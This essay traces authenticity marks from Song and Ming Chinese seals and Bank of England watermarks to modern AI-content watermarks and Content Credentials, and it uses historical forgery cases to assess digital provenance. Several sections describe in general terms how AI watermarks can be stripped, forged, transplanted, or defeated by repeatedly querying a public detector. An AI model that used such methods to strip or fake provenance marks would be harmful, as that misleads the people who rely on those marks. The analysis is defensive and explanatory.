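# Seals and watermarks on paper money as precedents for marking AI-generated content

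## What does an authenticity mark have to do?

An authenticity mark is a feature someone adds to an object so that others can test a claim about where it came from. Examples include the watermark in a banknote and the wax seal on a letter. Paper money depends on such marks more than most things do, because a note is worth far more than its paper and people accept notes from strangers.

Companies that build generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, now also mark its output, mainly with digital watermarks and Content Credentials. A digital watermark is a pattern added to text, pixels or sound that software can detect. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required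 AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives that law as the company's reason for watermarking Claude's text.

The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, traces watermarks to 13th-century mills that fixed thin wire patterns to their paper moulds to identify the paper's maker or quality. By the 18th century, watermarks had become an essential defence against forged currency. The borrowed name suggests that a digital mark does for a picture what a watermark does for a banknote.

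Both kinds of mark support a claim about where something came from, not whether its content is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for digital credentials, leaves the checker to decide whether to believe what an authentic credential contains. This distinction hardly matters for banknotes, since a note is good money if the central bank issued it, but it matters a great deal for pictures. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) cites human rights organisations that attribute most visual misinformation to unaltered images used out of context. A record of who took a photograph and when might expose some of this misuse, but a mark showing only that a camera took it would not.

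### The four parties

Every mark involves an issuer, who applies it, and a holder, who has the marked item. A checker tests the mark, and an adversary wants the checker to reach the wrong answer. The W3C standard includes the first three roles but uses the term "verifier" for the checker. Dublin Core, a body that maintains standards for describing data, compares the arrangement to carrying a physical card, which the holder can show to anyone without the issuer's permission. Banknotes similarly allow a public check, a test that anyone can carry out without the issuer's help, permission or secret.

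People have a reason to check the money they are offered, because anyone who accepts a counterfeit is left with the loss. In 2007 the American public lost about $61.4 million this way, according to *The New $5 Bill and Counterfeit Deterrence*, a U.S. government fact sheet on the 2008 redesign. That was tiny compared with the more than $770 billion in circulation, but each loss fell on a particular person. Someone who believes a fake picture and forwards it to friends rarely suffers such a direct loss.

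How hard a mark is to forge depends on who is trying to forge it. In *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study for the agency that prints US notes, a National Research Council committee planned its features around four classes of counterfeiter: the opportunist with a home printer, the petty criminal, the professional and the hostile state. It left out a fifth class, the "primitive" counterfeiter, as too minor to worry about. The committee thought its proposed features could deter opportunists, petty criminals and some professionals, but probably not states. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft reached a similar view of digital marks in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). They expect the most advanced attackers, such as nation states, to be able to defeat even the best current forms of signed records and watermarks.

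### Forging, stripping and transplanting

Forging means making a false mark that passes the test. For hundreds of years a banknote forger needed artistic and technical skill and a good deal of money. Cheap scanners, printers and graphics software began to change that in the 1980s. The National Research Council committee observed that forgers who use this equipment simulate a genuine note without repeating the process that makes one. Digital equipment accounted for less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and for 54 percent in 2005.

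A visible logo in the corner of a picture can be misused in the same way. Someone could paste an AI company's logo onto a real news photograph, and viewers who trusted the logo would dismiss the photograph as synthetic. Young and colleagues consider visible marks useful for honest disclosure but weak against people who mean to deceive.

Stripping means removing a mark while keeping the item useful. People seldom want to do this to money, except when the mark is anti-theft ink. Some cash machines and armoured vans hold devices that stain the notes when criminals break in, and the criminals then try to wash or bleach the stain away. The European Central Bank's *Damaged and ink-stained banknotes* warns that the chemicals can discolour a note and damage its security features. Bleaching therefore tends to leave evidence, and the bank tells the public to refuse bleached notes as well as stained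 ones.

Content Credentials sit in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the image, so a picture can lose them and still look exactly the same. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges that re-saving the file, converting its format or taking a screenshot can all remove them. This often happens without any harmful intent. Collomosse and Parsons reported in 2024 that every social media site routinely removed this metadata from the images passing through it.

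Transplanting means moving or copying a real mark onto an item it was not made for. American counterfeiters did this by removing the ink from a $5 note and making the paper look like a $100 note. The paper and watermark were genuine, and both denominations had a portrait watermark in the same place, so a cashier who checked only for a watermark would have accepted the note. A cashier who looked at the face in the watermark would have seen Abraham Lincoln instead of Benjamin Franklin. The U.S. government responded in 2008 by replacing Lincoln's portrait in the $5 watermark with a large numeral 5, which made the watermark indicate the note's value more clearly.

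The digital equivalent is to copy a watermark from one image into another, or to swap one file's signed record for another's. Collomosse and Parsons treat both as possible for a determined adversary. If someone copied an AI generator's watermark into a real photograph, a detector that tested only for the watermark would find an authentic mark and report the photograph as AI-made.

### Features for the eye and features for machines

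*Decoding Dollars*, the official guide to the $100 note, describes how to check a note in a few seconds by feeling the paper, tilting the note and holding it to the light, where a faint image of Franklin is visible from either side. Notes also carry features that shoppers can't see. The banknote industry grades security features on a four-level scale, which Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* credits to the European Central Bank. Level 1 features need only the naked eye. Level 2 features need a tool or reading device of the kind a shop might have. Level 3 features are covert, generally rare chemicals or compounds that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify. Level 4 features require forensic examination.

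The levels exist because people check notes under different conditions. The National Research Council committee noted that a cashier has to check quickly and inconspicuously, since customers take offence at open suspicion. A bank teller may look carefully but not for long. A blind person needs something to feel or hear. When the committee tried to give each proposed feature a single overall score, the scores came out nearly equal, because each feature was good for some purposes but not all.

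Some digital marks are also visible to people and others are not, but who can test them matters more. Young and colleagues class watermarks by who has the means to test them: a small internal group (private), licensed outsiders such as journalists and platforms (restricted), or everyone (public). An invisible mark can still be open to a public check. For example, a Content Credential can't be seen by looking at a picture, but anyone can read it with free software.

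Claude's text watermark, a pattern in the model's choice of words, is invisible, and not everyone can check for it. Anthropic says that detecting the pattern takes a key and that AI watermarks "differ substantially from their namesakes on banknotes", which are visible to the naked eye. In late 2026 Anthropic offered a free checker for the signed records on Claude's files, but its watermark detector remained in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, along with some businesses. On the banknote scale the watermark is closest to level 3. Banknotes also have a watermark that any shopper can check, but Claude's text has no second mark of that kind.

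One reason to keep a detector private is that an adversary with unlimited use of it can alter a file, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues advise adding extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before making a detector public.

### Hashes and keys

Anyone who can examine a physical mark closely enough to check it has also seen what to imitate. Cryptography can let people check a mark without learning how to make one.

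The process starts with a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same file always gives the same hash, and that changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The hash can therefore stand in for the whole file.

The issuer then generates a linked pair of keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the secret key to itself and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the issuer's software combines the file's hash with the secret key, and the result is a digital signature. Anyone can then run a test on the file, the signature and the public key:

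- signature = Sign(secret key, file)
- Verify(public key, file, signature) = true or false

In Fairoze and colleagues' definition of security, the adversary has the public key, a file and a valid signature on that file. The scheme is unforgeable if the adversary still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any different file. Designers state a scheme's strength in bits. A scheme with *n* bits of security should withstand any attack of up to 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the number of steps it should withstand.

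Content Credentials rely on signatures of this kind. Claude's watermark instead uses the same key to shape the word choices and to detect them, so Anthropic cannot simply publish it as it could a public key.

A digital signature's weakness is that it matches only the exact file that was signed. Shrinking a signed photograph for a web page changes its hash, so the signature is no longer valid, although a person would call it the same picture. Digital watermarks tolerate such changes much better.

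### Marking the genuine and marking the synthetic

A watermark on paper money marks the note as genuine. An honest holder and the issuer both want the watermark to stay in the note, which is hard to spend without it. A forger tries to add something that looks like a watermark.

Unlike a banknote's watermark, an AI watermark marks the synthetic item, so someone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph gains by removing it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis broadly favourable to watermarking, describes most attacks as attempts at removal. It says the technique's purpose is to keep "honest people honest". According to the thesis, most criminal organisations and hostile states have the means to train their own generative models, and nothing obliges them to include a mark. The closest equivalent in cash is anti-theft ink, which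 also marks an item whose holder would like the mark gone.

A signed camera photograph is like paper money in that its holder, such as a photojournalist, has good reason to keep the mark. Google has its Pixel 10 phone attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photo its camera app takes, and Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* likens such a record to a "birth certificate". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media, according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. Whether the holder wants to keep a record depends on the claim in it, since the technology can be identical. Anthropic attaches the same kind of signed record to images that Claude makes, and someone using one of those images to deceive would want the record removed.

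The choice of what to mark also affects how people judge unmarked content. If only synthetic content is labelled, people wrongly take unlabelled content to be real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. For this reason, Google (2025) sorts media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI". But many honest photographs lack such proof because they come from cameras that don't sign their images, and Young and colleagues worry that the public will come to distrust these photographs. They also argue that a conventional offline camera cannot produce a record that deserves high confidence unless its hardware protects the signing process.

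Some deceivers want an AI mark to be present, so the reversal is not complete. A politician caught on camera, for example, would benefit if a detector classified the footage as synthetic. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for methods that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. An AI watermark therefore has to resist being forged or transplanted as well as being removed. Banknote designers have had the least reason to think about removal.

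### Five tests for a mark

The National Research Council committee wanted an ideal banknote feature to deter reproduction and make authentication easier. Digital marks need more properties than that, and Fairoze and colleagues consider three: resistance to forgery, survival of ordinary handling, and detection by the public. Signed metadata resists forgery and can be detected by the public, while watermarks survive ordinary handling. In early 2025, the researchers found no existing scheme with all three properties. They proved that such a scheme is possible in principle, but it would need image-matching models much harder to fool than those available at the time.

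Some of the demands conflict. If a watermark survives small edits, an adversary can make one small but damaging change to a marked image and circulate the result, which still carries the issuer's mark even though the issuer's model never produced it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single test cannot both tolerate edits and rule out this kind of forgery. They suggest using two tests, a tolerant one to find AI content and a strict one to decide whether a particular model produced exactly this item.

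A missing mark is evidence only if the checker knows that the issuer would have put one there. Even money does not always meet this condition. The United States began adding new security features to its notes in 1990 and has never recalled the older ones, so a genuine old note can lack a modern feature.

| Test | A mark passes if | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to forge | Only the issuer can make a mark that the checker accepts | An AI company's logo pasted onto a real photograph |
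| Hard to strip | Removing the mark spoils the item or leaves evidence | A signed record lost when someone takes a screenshot |
| Hard to transplant | A real mark fails the check on any other item | A $5 watermark in a false $100 note |
| Easy to check | The people who need the answer can get it quickly, without the issuer's permission | A text watermark that only approved organisations can test |
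| Informative when absent | A missing mark gives the checker good reason to draw a conclusion | An AI image from a model that never applied a mark |

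## How did seals authenticate Chinese paper money, and who could check them?

A Chinese seal is a carved block, often made of bronze, that its keeper coats with coloured paste and presses onto paper. Issuers of early paper money combined these stamps with printed pictures and handwritten signs. People in the market could see whether a note had these marks, but had more trouble telling whether the right person had made them. Taking the note to its issuer and asking for coins was a more reliable test, but it worked only while the issuer kept an exchange counter open.

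### Before the first notes

Tan's *Monetary Policy as Key to State Authority and Income in Tang China* credits the Tang dynasty (618–907) only with the precursor of paper money. Some histories date paper money itself to the Tang, including De Nieuwe Schatkamer's *Chinese paper money*, a page about a note in a Dutch money collection, which says notes were circulating by then. Horesh (2012), in *From Chengdu to Stockholm*, describes an early form called "flying cash" from the reign of Emperor Xianzong (806–820). A merchant deposited money with the imperial treasury, carried a paper slip to another province and cashed it there at a tax depot. The slips were used for these transfers and did not pass from shopper to shopper.

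Pictures of supposed early notes deserve even more suspicion. The American Numismatic Society's *Chinese Notes Update* reports that Bruce Smith, who has studied Chinese money for forty years, considers one influential Chinese catalogue a fraud. The catalogue is supposedly from the early nineteenth century, but Smith says that none of the notes in it ever existed. In 1918 Andrew McFarland Davis, an authority on American colonial notes, published descriptions and illustrations taken from it, and later writers relied on him. A picture of a Tang banknote may therefore come from this catalogue.

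### Hidden marks on merchants' notes

Paper money in the full sense began under the Song dynasty in Sichuan, in south-west China, where people used iron coins. Tian Qiuping (田秋平, 2016), in *潞州交子印版考*, a study of an early printing plate, quotes a Song record that ten strings of small iron coins, at a nominal 1,000 coins to the string, weighed 65 jin, or about 40 kilograms. After a revolt in 993 made iron coins harder to move, some merchants paid with paper bills, or jiaozi, that stood for the coins. Horesh reports that the bills became established over the next ten years despite frequent forgeries.

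Li You, a Song writer whom Tian Qiuping quotes, described how the rich merchant houses made their notes. They met at set times and printed on one kind of paper, with pictures of buildings and people. Each shop then added its signature and its own secret sign, with red and black intermixed, as a private mark. When a customer handed over coins, the shop wrote the amount on the note, with no upper limit. Tian Qiuping takes the red and black to be two-colour printing, but Li You's wording could also describe red marks that a clerk stamped or wrote by hand over black print.

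A trader in the market could feel the paper, recognise the picture and perhaps know the signature. But only the shop's staff knew the secret sign, and they could check for it when someone brought the note in to exchange for coins. The secrecy made forging harder, since a forger could easily miss the sign and leave it out. It also forced a trader to accept a note before finding out whether it was genuine, and Li You wrote that people used these notes both near the shops and far away from them.

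Other Song businesses made marks for their customers to recognise. *The Shadow of Prosperity* (Lin, 2019) describes a surviving copper printing plate from a needle shop in Ji'nan, which shows a white rabbit and some advertising text. Lin thinks that craftsmen used such marks to prevent counterfeiting, partly because the inscriptions include a word meaning "to distinguish". Customers could look for the rabbit without asking the shop, but anyone who wanted to copy the mark could see it too.

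In 1005 the prefect of Chengdu, Zhang Yong, limited the right to issue jiaozi to sixteen leading merchant houses. According to Horesh, he wanted to support the notes' value, because merchants had often issued too many. The limit also left traders with fewer signatures to learn. But by 1020 the notes were losing value again and the houses did not always honour them. A house could recognise its own secret sign on a note and still be unable or unwilling to pay. Zhang's successor, Kou Jian, ordered the houses to shut down, which led to popular protests.

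### The prefecture's seal

The next prefect, Xue Tian, brought jiaozi back in 1023 as government money. In a report to the court that Tian Qiuping quotes, Xue wrote that the official notes were the same size as the private ones and that his government stamped them with the prefecture's bronze seal. The stamp served the same purpose as the shops' earlier signatures. An office now held the seal, and a trader who could read the impression knew which office backed the note.

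Xue also set up bureaus that exchanged notes for coins, and coins for notes, for a 3 percent fee. A trader who doubted a note could take it there. The clerks presumably had genuine notes to compare it with, and if they paid out, he knew they had accepted it as genuine. In the market he could only compare the stamp with others he had seen, which might expose a clumsy forgery but couldn't rule out a careful one.

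A seal leaves the same design on every note, whereas a digital signature is different for every file. A forger who carved one convincing copy could therefore stamp as many notes as he could print. Guarding the real seal mattered just as much, because if a clerk borrowed it for an evening, even the exchange bureau could not have told his impressions from official ones by looking at them.

Notes had other protections besides the seal. By the early twelfth century, according to the University of Oxford's *Printing and the state*, the central government was issuing tens of millions of notes a year, on special paper and with elaborate designs in several colours, to prevent counterfeiting. A trader could check the paper by feel without knowing anything about seals. Forgers also had to find or make similar paper before they could start printing.

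### Huizi and the end of free exchange

Huizi, the main paper money of the Southern Song (1127–1279), also began as private bills. *南宋臨安と東南会子*, Takahashi's (高橋) study of these notes in the capital, Lin'an (now Hangzhou), describes how the government took them over. In 1160 the government was preparing for war and running out of copper coins, so it had the city's prefecture take control of bills that local financiers were issuing. From February 1161 a government Huizi Office printed the notes and exchanged them for coins. The notes were worth one, two or three strings, at an official rate of 770 copper coins to the string. Official Song notes also carried stamped seals, usually red.

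Many of the people who had to judge whether these notes were genuine had no training in doing so. Officials and soldiers in the capital received part of their pay in huizi from March 1161. Later the government also gave notes to street traders and beggars as poor relief. In the cold early months of 1173, it gave poor people 200 coins' worth of huizi each, along with some rice. These recipients could hardly afford to lose even that to a forgery, and they were unlikely to have studied the official stamp.

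In March 1168 the government closed the Huizi Office and began issuing new notes that it would not normally convert into coins. Holders could still use them for some payments to the state. For example, merchants paid partly in huizi for vouchers for salt, tea and alum, which were state monopolies. Takahashi calculates from the 1170 sales target that at least 1.6 million strings a year could return to the government this way. Around the 1190s the treasury also paid out a few thousand strings of coins a day to buy notes back. Each of these transactions gave officials a chance to refuse forgeries. But a trader could no longer count on being able to check a note by asking to exchange it for coins.

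According to Lin, forged notes became a concern for the state in the Southern Song, after official notes had come into wide use. People more or less accepted fake coins at a lower value, but not fake notes. The difference makes sense, because a fake coin still contained metal, while a note found to be fake was only used paper. Lin also finds that Song law codes reserved severe punishments, up to exile, for counterfeiting a short list of things that included currency, while people who sold shoddy or fake goods in the market faced fines and whipping.

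### Notes with an end date

Xue's government gave each issue of jiaozi a limited life. Horesh puts it at three years and Tian Qiuping at two full years. They may mean the same thing, since two full years can fall across three calendar years. At the end of the term, holders had to exchange their notes for new ones. The rules also capped each issue at about 1.25 million strings and required the exchange bureaus to hold 360,000 strings in coins, or about 29 percent of that cap.

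These terms limited how long a forgery could last. A good forgery might pass unnoticed between traders for a year or two. When its term ended, its holder had to bring it to a government counter, where clerks could compare it with genuine notes before replacing it. The forger also had to make a new plate, because his old one no longer matched the notes in use. Issues were easy to tell apart, since in the thirteenth century Lin'an's tax stations had to collect 420,000 strings a year specifically in eighteenth-issue huizi.

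Horesh and Takahashi describe the terms as rules for managing the money supply, so the effect on forgery is an inference from how the exchange worked. The check came too late for the last holder, who lost the money if the clerks refused the note. Checking the notes also took a lot of work. The first issue of the new huizi, in 1168, was limited to 10 million strings. At that limit, even if every note had been worth three strings, the clerks would have had more than three million notes to examine.

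In 1168 the Southern Song government set a three-year term for each issue of notes and prepared a second issue to replace the first, but it soon weakened this rule. In January 1169 it released the second issue early and let both circulate together, which doubled the amount in use. The second issue stayed valid for five years, and the third and fourth for nine years each. During the wars of the thirteenth century, three issues sometimes circulated at once. After a great fire in Lin'an in 1231, the government needed money for rebuilding, so it spent sixteenth-issue notes that it had set aside to replace the fourteenth.

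Longer terms gave forgers more time before a clerk examined their work. Overlapping terms also made notes harder for honest traders to check, since they had to recognise two or three valid issues instead of one.

### A printing plate of uncertain date

No archaeologist has yet dug up a jiaozi, according to Tian Qiuping, so historians depend heavily on written descriptions. Many books reproduce a bronze printing plate that first appeared in a Japanese work of 1935. It has ten coins at the top, a rule in the middle about where people could use the note, and three people carrying sacks in front of a storehouse at the bottom. This scene fits Li You's description of buildings and figures. The plate also suggests that anyone with a good copy of it could print everything on a note except the handwriting and the stamps.

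Tian Qiuping argues that officials used the plate to print jiaozi in Luzhou, in northern China, during a short trial of paper money there in 1069 and 1070. Part of the argument is that the inscription excludes Sichuan and mentions a rate of 770 coins, which Tian Qiuping says was used only in the early and middle Song. But Takahashi gives evidence that the government set the same rate for huizi in 1161, and that the huizi of 1168 were valid in all Southern Song territory except Sichuan, so on those two points the plate could just as well date from a century later. There is also a story that someone found the plate in Shanxi, the province where Luzhou lay, but it comes largely from talk in the antiques trade.

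### Marco Polo on the vermilion seal

The fullest description of the sealing comes from Marco Polo, a Venetian traveller who visited China under Kublai Khan, the founder of the Mongol Yuan dynasty (1271–1368). According to the University of Oxford, his description of Chinese paper money is the most detailed of eight by Europeans from before Gutenberg's time.

By Polo's account, workers made dark sheets of paper from the inner bark of mulberry trees and cut them into pieces of different sizes. Several officials wrote their names on every piece and added their seals. Finally the chief officer, whom the Khan had appointed, coated his seal with vermilion, a red pigment, and pressed it onto the paper. The money was then "authentic," in the English translation, and the punishment for forging it was death.

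By this account, a sheet that lacked only the chief officer's red seal was not yet money. Requiring several other officials to add their names and seals would have made it harder for a dishonest one to issue notes alone, and would have let his superiors see who had approved a suspect note. China already had a similar custom. Lin mentions that craftsmen carved their names into their work so that the imperial government could control its quality.

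Polo was an admiring outsider, so his account needs some caution. He wrote that the Khan's yearly output cost nothing and must equal all the treasure in the world. If the output was anywhere near that large, it is hard to believe that several officials signed every piece by hand, and some of what he took for signatures may have been printing. The University of Oxford shows a Yuan note beside its bronze plate, and the printed design includes two strings of 100 coins each, in groups of ten. The picture would have let people who could not read see what the note was worth.

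Polo described how the notes were made but not how a shopkeeper tested one. A shopkeeper could look for the red stamp and compare it with the stamp on another note. All the marks Polo mentioned were on the surface of the paper, unlike the watermarks European issuers later used.

### Death for forgers, silver for informers

The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) first issued its own notes in 1375. The one-string note was larger than a sheet of A4. Six large characters at the top gave its name, the Great Ming Circulating Treasure Certificate, and a border of dragons ran around the sheet. Two columns of text declared that the note would circulate forever. In the centre, a picture of a string of 1,000 coins showed the note's value. All of this came from the printing plate, and officials then stamped the sheet with red seals.

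The lower part of the note had a box with the warning "The forger will be beheaded," in De Nieuwe Schatkamer's translation. Anyone who informed on a forger would receive 250 taels of silver (almost ten kilograms) and all the convict's property. Dutch guilder notes later carried a warning too, with milder penalties.

The warning encouraged other people to watch for forgers. It didn't help a shopkeeper test a note, since a forger would copy it along with everything else. A shopkeeper who discovered a bad note also had a reason to pass it on, because otherwise the loss was his. But a neighbour who had seen the printing blocks, or a supplier who wondered about a large order of paper, could earn a large reward by reporting the forger. The government promised to pay in silver, so the reward would keep its value even if the notes lost theirs.

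The design changed so little that it can't be used to date a note. According to the American Numismatic Society, the government kept printing the one-string notes into the sixteenth century, so a genuine example in a museum may be much younger than the first issue.

### Genuine notes that lost their value

An official seal linked a note to its issuer, but it didn't limit how many notes the issuer could stamp. By 1105 Sichuan's jiaozi had lost so much value that the government declared even genuine, stamped notes void unless holders exchanged them for a new kind of note, at a rate of four strings to one. The government then printed so many of the new notes to pay for war against Jurchen invaders from the north that these also became almost worthless.

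Zhou Xingji, a scholar of the time, thought the government could avoid this and keep paper money stable by holding coins worth two-thirds of the notes and paying them out on demand. The reserve Xue required in 1023 was less than half that proportion. After 1168, holders had no regular way to exchange huizi for coins, and by the thirteenth century a single issue could exceed 100 million strings.

The Ming government set no limit on how many notes it issued and kept no reserve of coins or silver to back them. Because the notes never expired, it also gave up the regular exchanges in which people had once returned old notes. By 1425, fifty years after the first issue, Ming paper money had lost more than 99 percent of its value against gold, according to the University of Oxford, which blames the temptation to print too much. Even notes with the right paper, the right dragons and a genuine red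 seal lost that value.

Wear could also make a genuine note worth less than its printed value. From 1376, people could pay a fee of 30 coins to exchange worn notes for new ones. The government restricted these exchanges in 1380, and traders began to accept old notes only at a discount.

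## How did the watermark let anyone test a banknote, and how did forgers respond?

Chinese officials printed and stamped their marks onto finished paper, so a forger with a good copy of the blocks could add them to any similar sheet. A paper watermark forms while the sheet is still wet pulp. It suited European banks because a shopkeeper could look for it without asking the bank, and a forger could not add it with a printing press.

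### A design in the thickness of the sheet

Papermakers of the time beat rags in water into a thin pulp. A worker dipped a mould, a wooden frame with a floor of fine wires, into the pulp and lifted it out level. Water drained between the wires and left a layer of tangled fibres. To add a watermark, a craftsman bent a wire into a letter or picture and fastened it to the floor of the mould. This wire stood slightly higher than the others, so fewer fibres settled over it, and the finished sheet was thinner along the lines of the design.

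A watermark is hard to see on a shop counter, but against a window or a candle it shows up as bright lines because the thinner paper lets more light through. Printing ink, by contrast, darkens whatever it covers. The checker needs no secret, only a light and knowledge of which design to expect.

Every sheet from one mould has the same design, so an issuer who owns the mould can mark another thousand sheets at almost no extra cost. A forger who wants an exact copy spends most of his money at the start, on a mould, a vat and someone who can use them.

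Altering the ink on a genuine note leaves its watermark intact, as with the bleached American $5 notes. A magazine article of 1850, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes a highwayman who did this in 1758. He held up one of the northern mails, stole several Bank of England notes and spent them along the road, one at every change of horses. The Bank had advertised the notes' numbers and dates, so he changed every figure 1 he could find into a 4. Nobody on the road objected. The Bank noticed the change when the notes came back and refused to pay the last holder, who sued. The Lord Chief Justice ruled that anyone who had given fair value for such a note in ordinary trade was entitled to payment from the Bank.

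### From Italian mills to the Bank of England

British Notes, a website for collectors, dates the first watermark to 1282, at Fabriano in Italy. In the 1660s, Stockholms Banco, the Swedish bank that issued Europe's first banknotes, used watermarked paper for its notes. Its officers also signed and sealed the notes by hand, much as Marco Polo had described officials doing in China, so the watermark was one protection among several.

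The Bank of England opened in 1694. Its earliest ordinary notes were entirely handwritten, according to the Bank's own short history, and forgers had copied some of its paper by 1695. From 1697 the Sutton Courtenay Mill in Berkshire supplied the Bank with watermarked paper for its smaller notes, according to British Notes. Rice Watkins introduced the watermark, which had a looped border and a scroll. Forging a Bank note became a capital crime, also in 1697.

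The Bank also had a seal, a figure of Britannia, but it was printed on the notes as part of the design, so it didn't show that an officer had handled them. To show that, a clerk numbered, dated and signed each note by hand. Like the private signs of the Sichuan merchants, these marks were far easier for the issuer's own staff to judge than for a shopkeeper. The watermark was the feature outsiders had the best chance of checking.

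In 1724 the Bank moved its contract to the mills of Henri Portal, who could provide a steady supply of paper with a more distinctive watermark. Having one supplier also made the paper easier to guard. Genuine blank paper would have been very valuable to a forger because it already had the watermark, the hardest part of a note to forge.

### Laws about moulds and paper

Anyone with an accurate copy of the mould could make paper that passed the same test as the Bank's. The Bank could supervise a mill it paid, but not every craftsman who could shape the wire for a mould. In 1773 Parliament therefore made it a capital crime to make paper watermarked with the Bank's words without authorisation. Under the same Act, a person could be imprisoned for six months for engraving a bill or promissory note with the words "Bank of England" or "Bank post bill", or with a sum in white letters on a black ground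 like the Bank's.

The lighter penalty covered people who weren't necessarily forging anything. Princeton Audubon Prints' *1773 Bank Of England Notes Act* reproduces the Act's full title, which refers to people "obtaining a false Credit" by imitating the Bank's notes. A merchant could do this by issuing his own notes in a similar style, so that customers thought they were safer than they were.

A trial four years later shows how a forger depended on other tradesmen. The Newgate Calendar's *James Elliot* reports that Elliot had asked a mould-maker for a pair of fine moulds. He also paid ten guineas for three copper plates to print notes of £20, £50 and £100. A printer named Ryland printed fifty notes for him and received three guineas, about 84 times the usual price. The high price may have kept Ryland quiet for a while, but he later identified the notes in court. The workmanship was poor,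 and the £50 note lacked the word "pounds". Elliot's lawyer argued that the note couldn't count as a counterfeit without that word. The judges disagreed, and Elliot was hanged in March 1778.

Later law focused even more on the equipment. Section 14 of the *Forgery Act 1861* made it an offence to make, use or knowingly possess a mould for paper containing the words "Bank of England" or "Bank of Ireland", wavy lines, or a sum of money in words. The accused had to prove a lawful excuse. A constable who found such a mould could therefore act before any forged note appeared. The law could include wavy lines because ordinary moulds left straight ones, so few honest papermakers needed a wavy mould.

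### John Mathison imitates the watermark

Richard Vaughan, the first well-known forger of Bank of England notes, did not attempt a watermark. At his trial in 1758, a Bank clerk admitted that the forged note somewhat resembled a real one, but pointed out that its number, 13,840, was higher than any the Bank had reached. Holding the note to the light would have shown that the paper was plain, and reading it carefully would have shown that the second "n" was missing from "England".

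John Mathison, a watchmaker from Gretna Green in Scotland, was far more capable. He had taught himself to engrave and imitate signatures, so he did not need a printer like Ryland. After forging notes of the Darlington Bank and the Royal Bank of Scotland, he took lodgings in the Strand, London, in late February 1779. By 12 March, according to Dickens Journals Online, he had engraved his plates, imitated the watermark, printed several notes and spent them.

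Mathison found a way to imitate a watermark on ordinary finished paper, so he did not have to make any paper himself. The imitation went undetected for some time. The laws about moulds rested on the assumption that a forger had to repeat the papermaker's process, but Mathison only had to reproduce the watermark's appearance, which was all that a shopkeeper with a candle could test.

Mathison often went to the Bank to change notes of one value for another, which gave him originals to copy, and the clerks came to know him. When a dispute arose over a note in a payment of £7,000 from the Stamp Office, he announced from some distance away that it was good. The clerks wondered how he could know, and their enquiries led to his arrest.

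The 1850 article has an experienced Bank clerk declare at the trial that he couldn't tell whether one of the notes was forged. The article may have embellished this, since it was written for a popular magazine seventy years after the event. Mathison offered to reveal how he had forged the watermark in return for mercy, so he evidently thought the Bank would value his method. The offer failed, and he died on 28 July 1779. A pamphlet soon appeared, *Memoirs of the life of John Matthieson*. According to its title page, he had asked for it himself to prevent "spurious publications".

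If the Bank had accepted, it would have learned what its clerks should look for. It would also have spared a forger because of his skill, and the next forger might have expected the same bargain.

### Small notes for people who had never seen one

Until 1793 the Bank issued no notes as small as £5. Its notes passed mainly between wealthy, educated people who saw them often, so most of the public had not yet had to check a watermark. In the fourteen years before the Bank issued small notes, the courts convicted only three people of the capital crime of forgery, according to Dickens Journals Online.

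That changed in 1797, when Britain was at war with France and rumours of an invasion led people to withdraw gold from the Bank at an unprecedented rate. On 26 February the government ordered the Bank to stop paying in gold. The order and the Acts that renewed it lasted until 1821, a period known as the Restriction. To keep money in circulation, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. As with the Southern Song's huizi after 1168, people could no longer count on the issuer to exchange a note for coin.

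The new notes had black printing on one side of watermarked paper, with a handwritten number and a clerk's dated signature. London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007) describes them as easy to forge, copy or alter. Many of the people who now received them were handling paper money for the first time, and some couldn't read. A person who has never seen a genuine watermark can hold a note to the light and see a design, but has nothing to compare it with.

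Even an experienced trader could misjudge a note. *Taking Money from Strangers* (2021), a study of London shopkeepers and forged notes, opens with William King, a grocer in Chelsea. One night in November 1817, Stephen Clifton bought a quarter of a pound of tea from him and paid with a £1 note. When King's wife scolded him for giving change to a stranger, he answered that the note seemed to be a good one, "for it had the water-mark." He then heard whistling in the street, went out, and saw Clifton join two other men, one of whom said they had done it cleverly. The greengrocer next door had also just changed a £1 note for tea.

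King checked the watermark, as the public was meant to, and was misled. His wife's rule about strangers would have protected him better. The study finds that London traders often took a similar approach. They examined the customer as well as the note, asked neighbours and family for a second opinion, and preferred buyers who seemed local. Refusing every unfamiliar customer would have ruined a shop in a city of strangers. But a trader who passed on a bad note to avoid the loss risked a charge of "uttering", which meant knowingly spending a forged note.

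### Forged notes, trials and executions

Forged notes were easy to buy. Networks that already dealt in false coin, mainly around Birmingham and in Lancashire, began to sell them too. In 1809 a witness told a court in Lancaster that a man could buy enough forged notes in Birmingham "to load a jackass." The skilled forgers stayed in the background while poorer people took the notes into shops. *Printing the inimitable*, an essay on banknote design, reports that the Bank detected 3,000 forged notes in 1803 and 31,000 in 1817.

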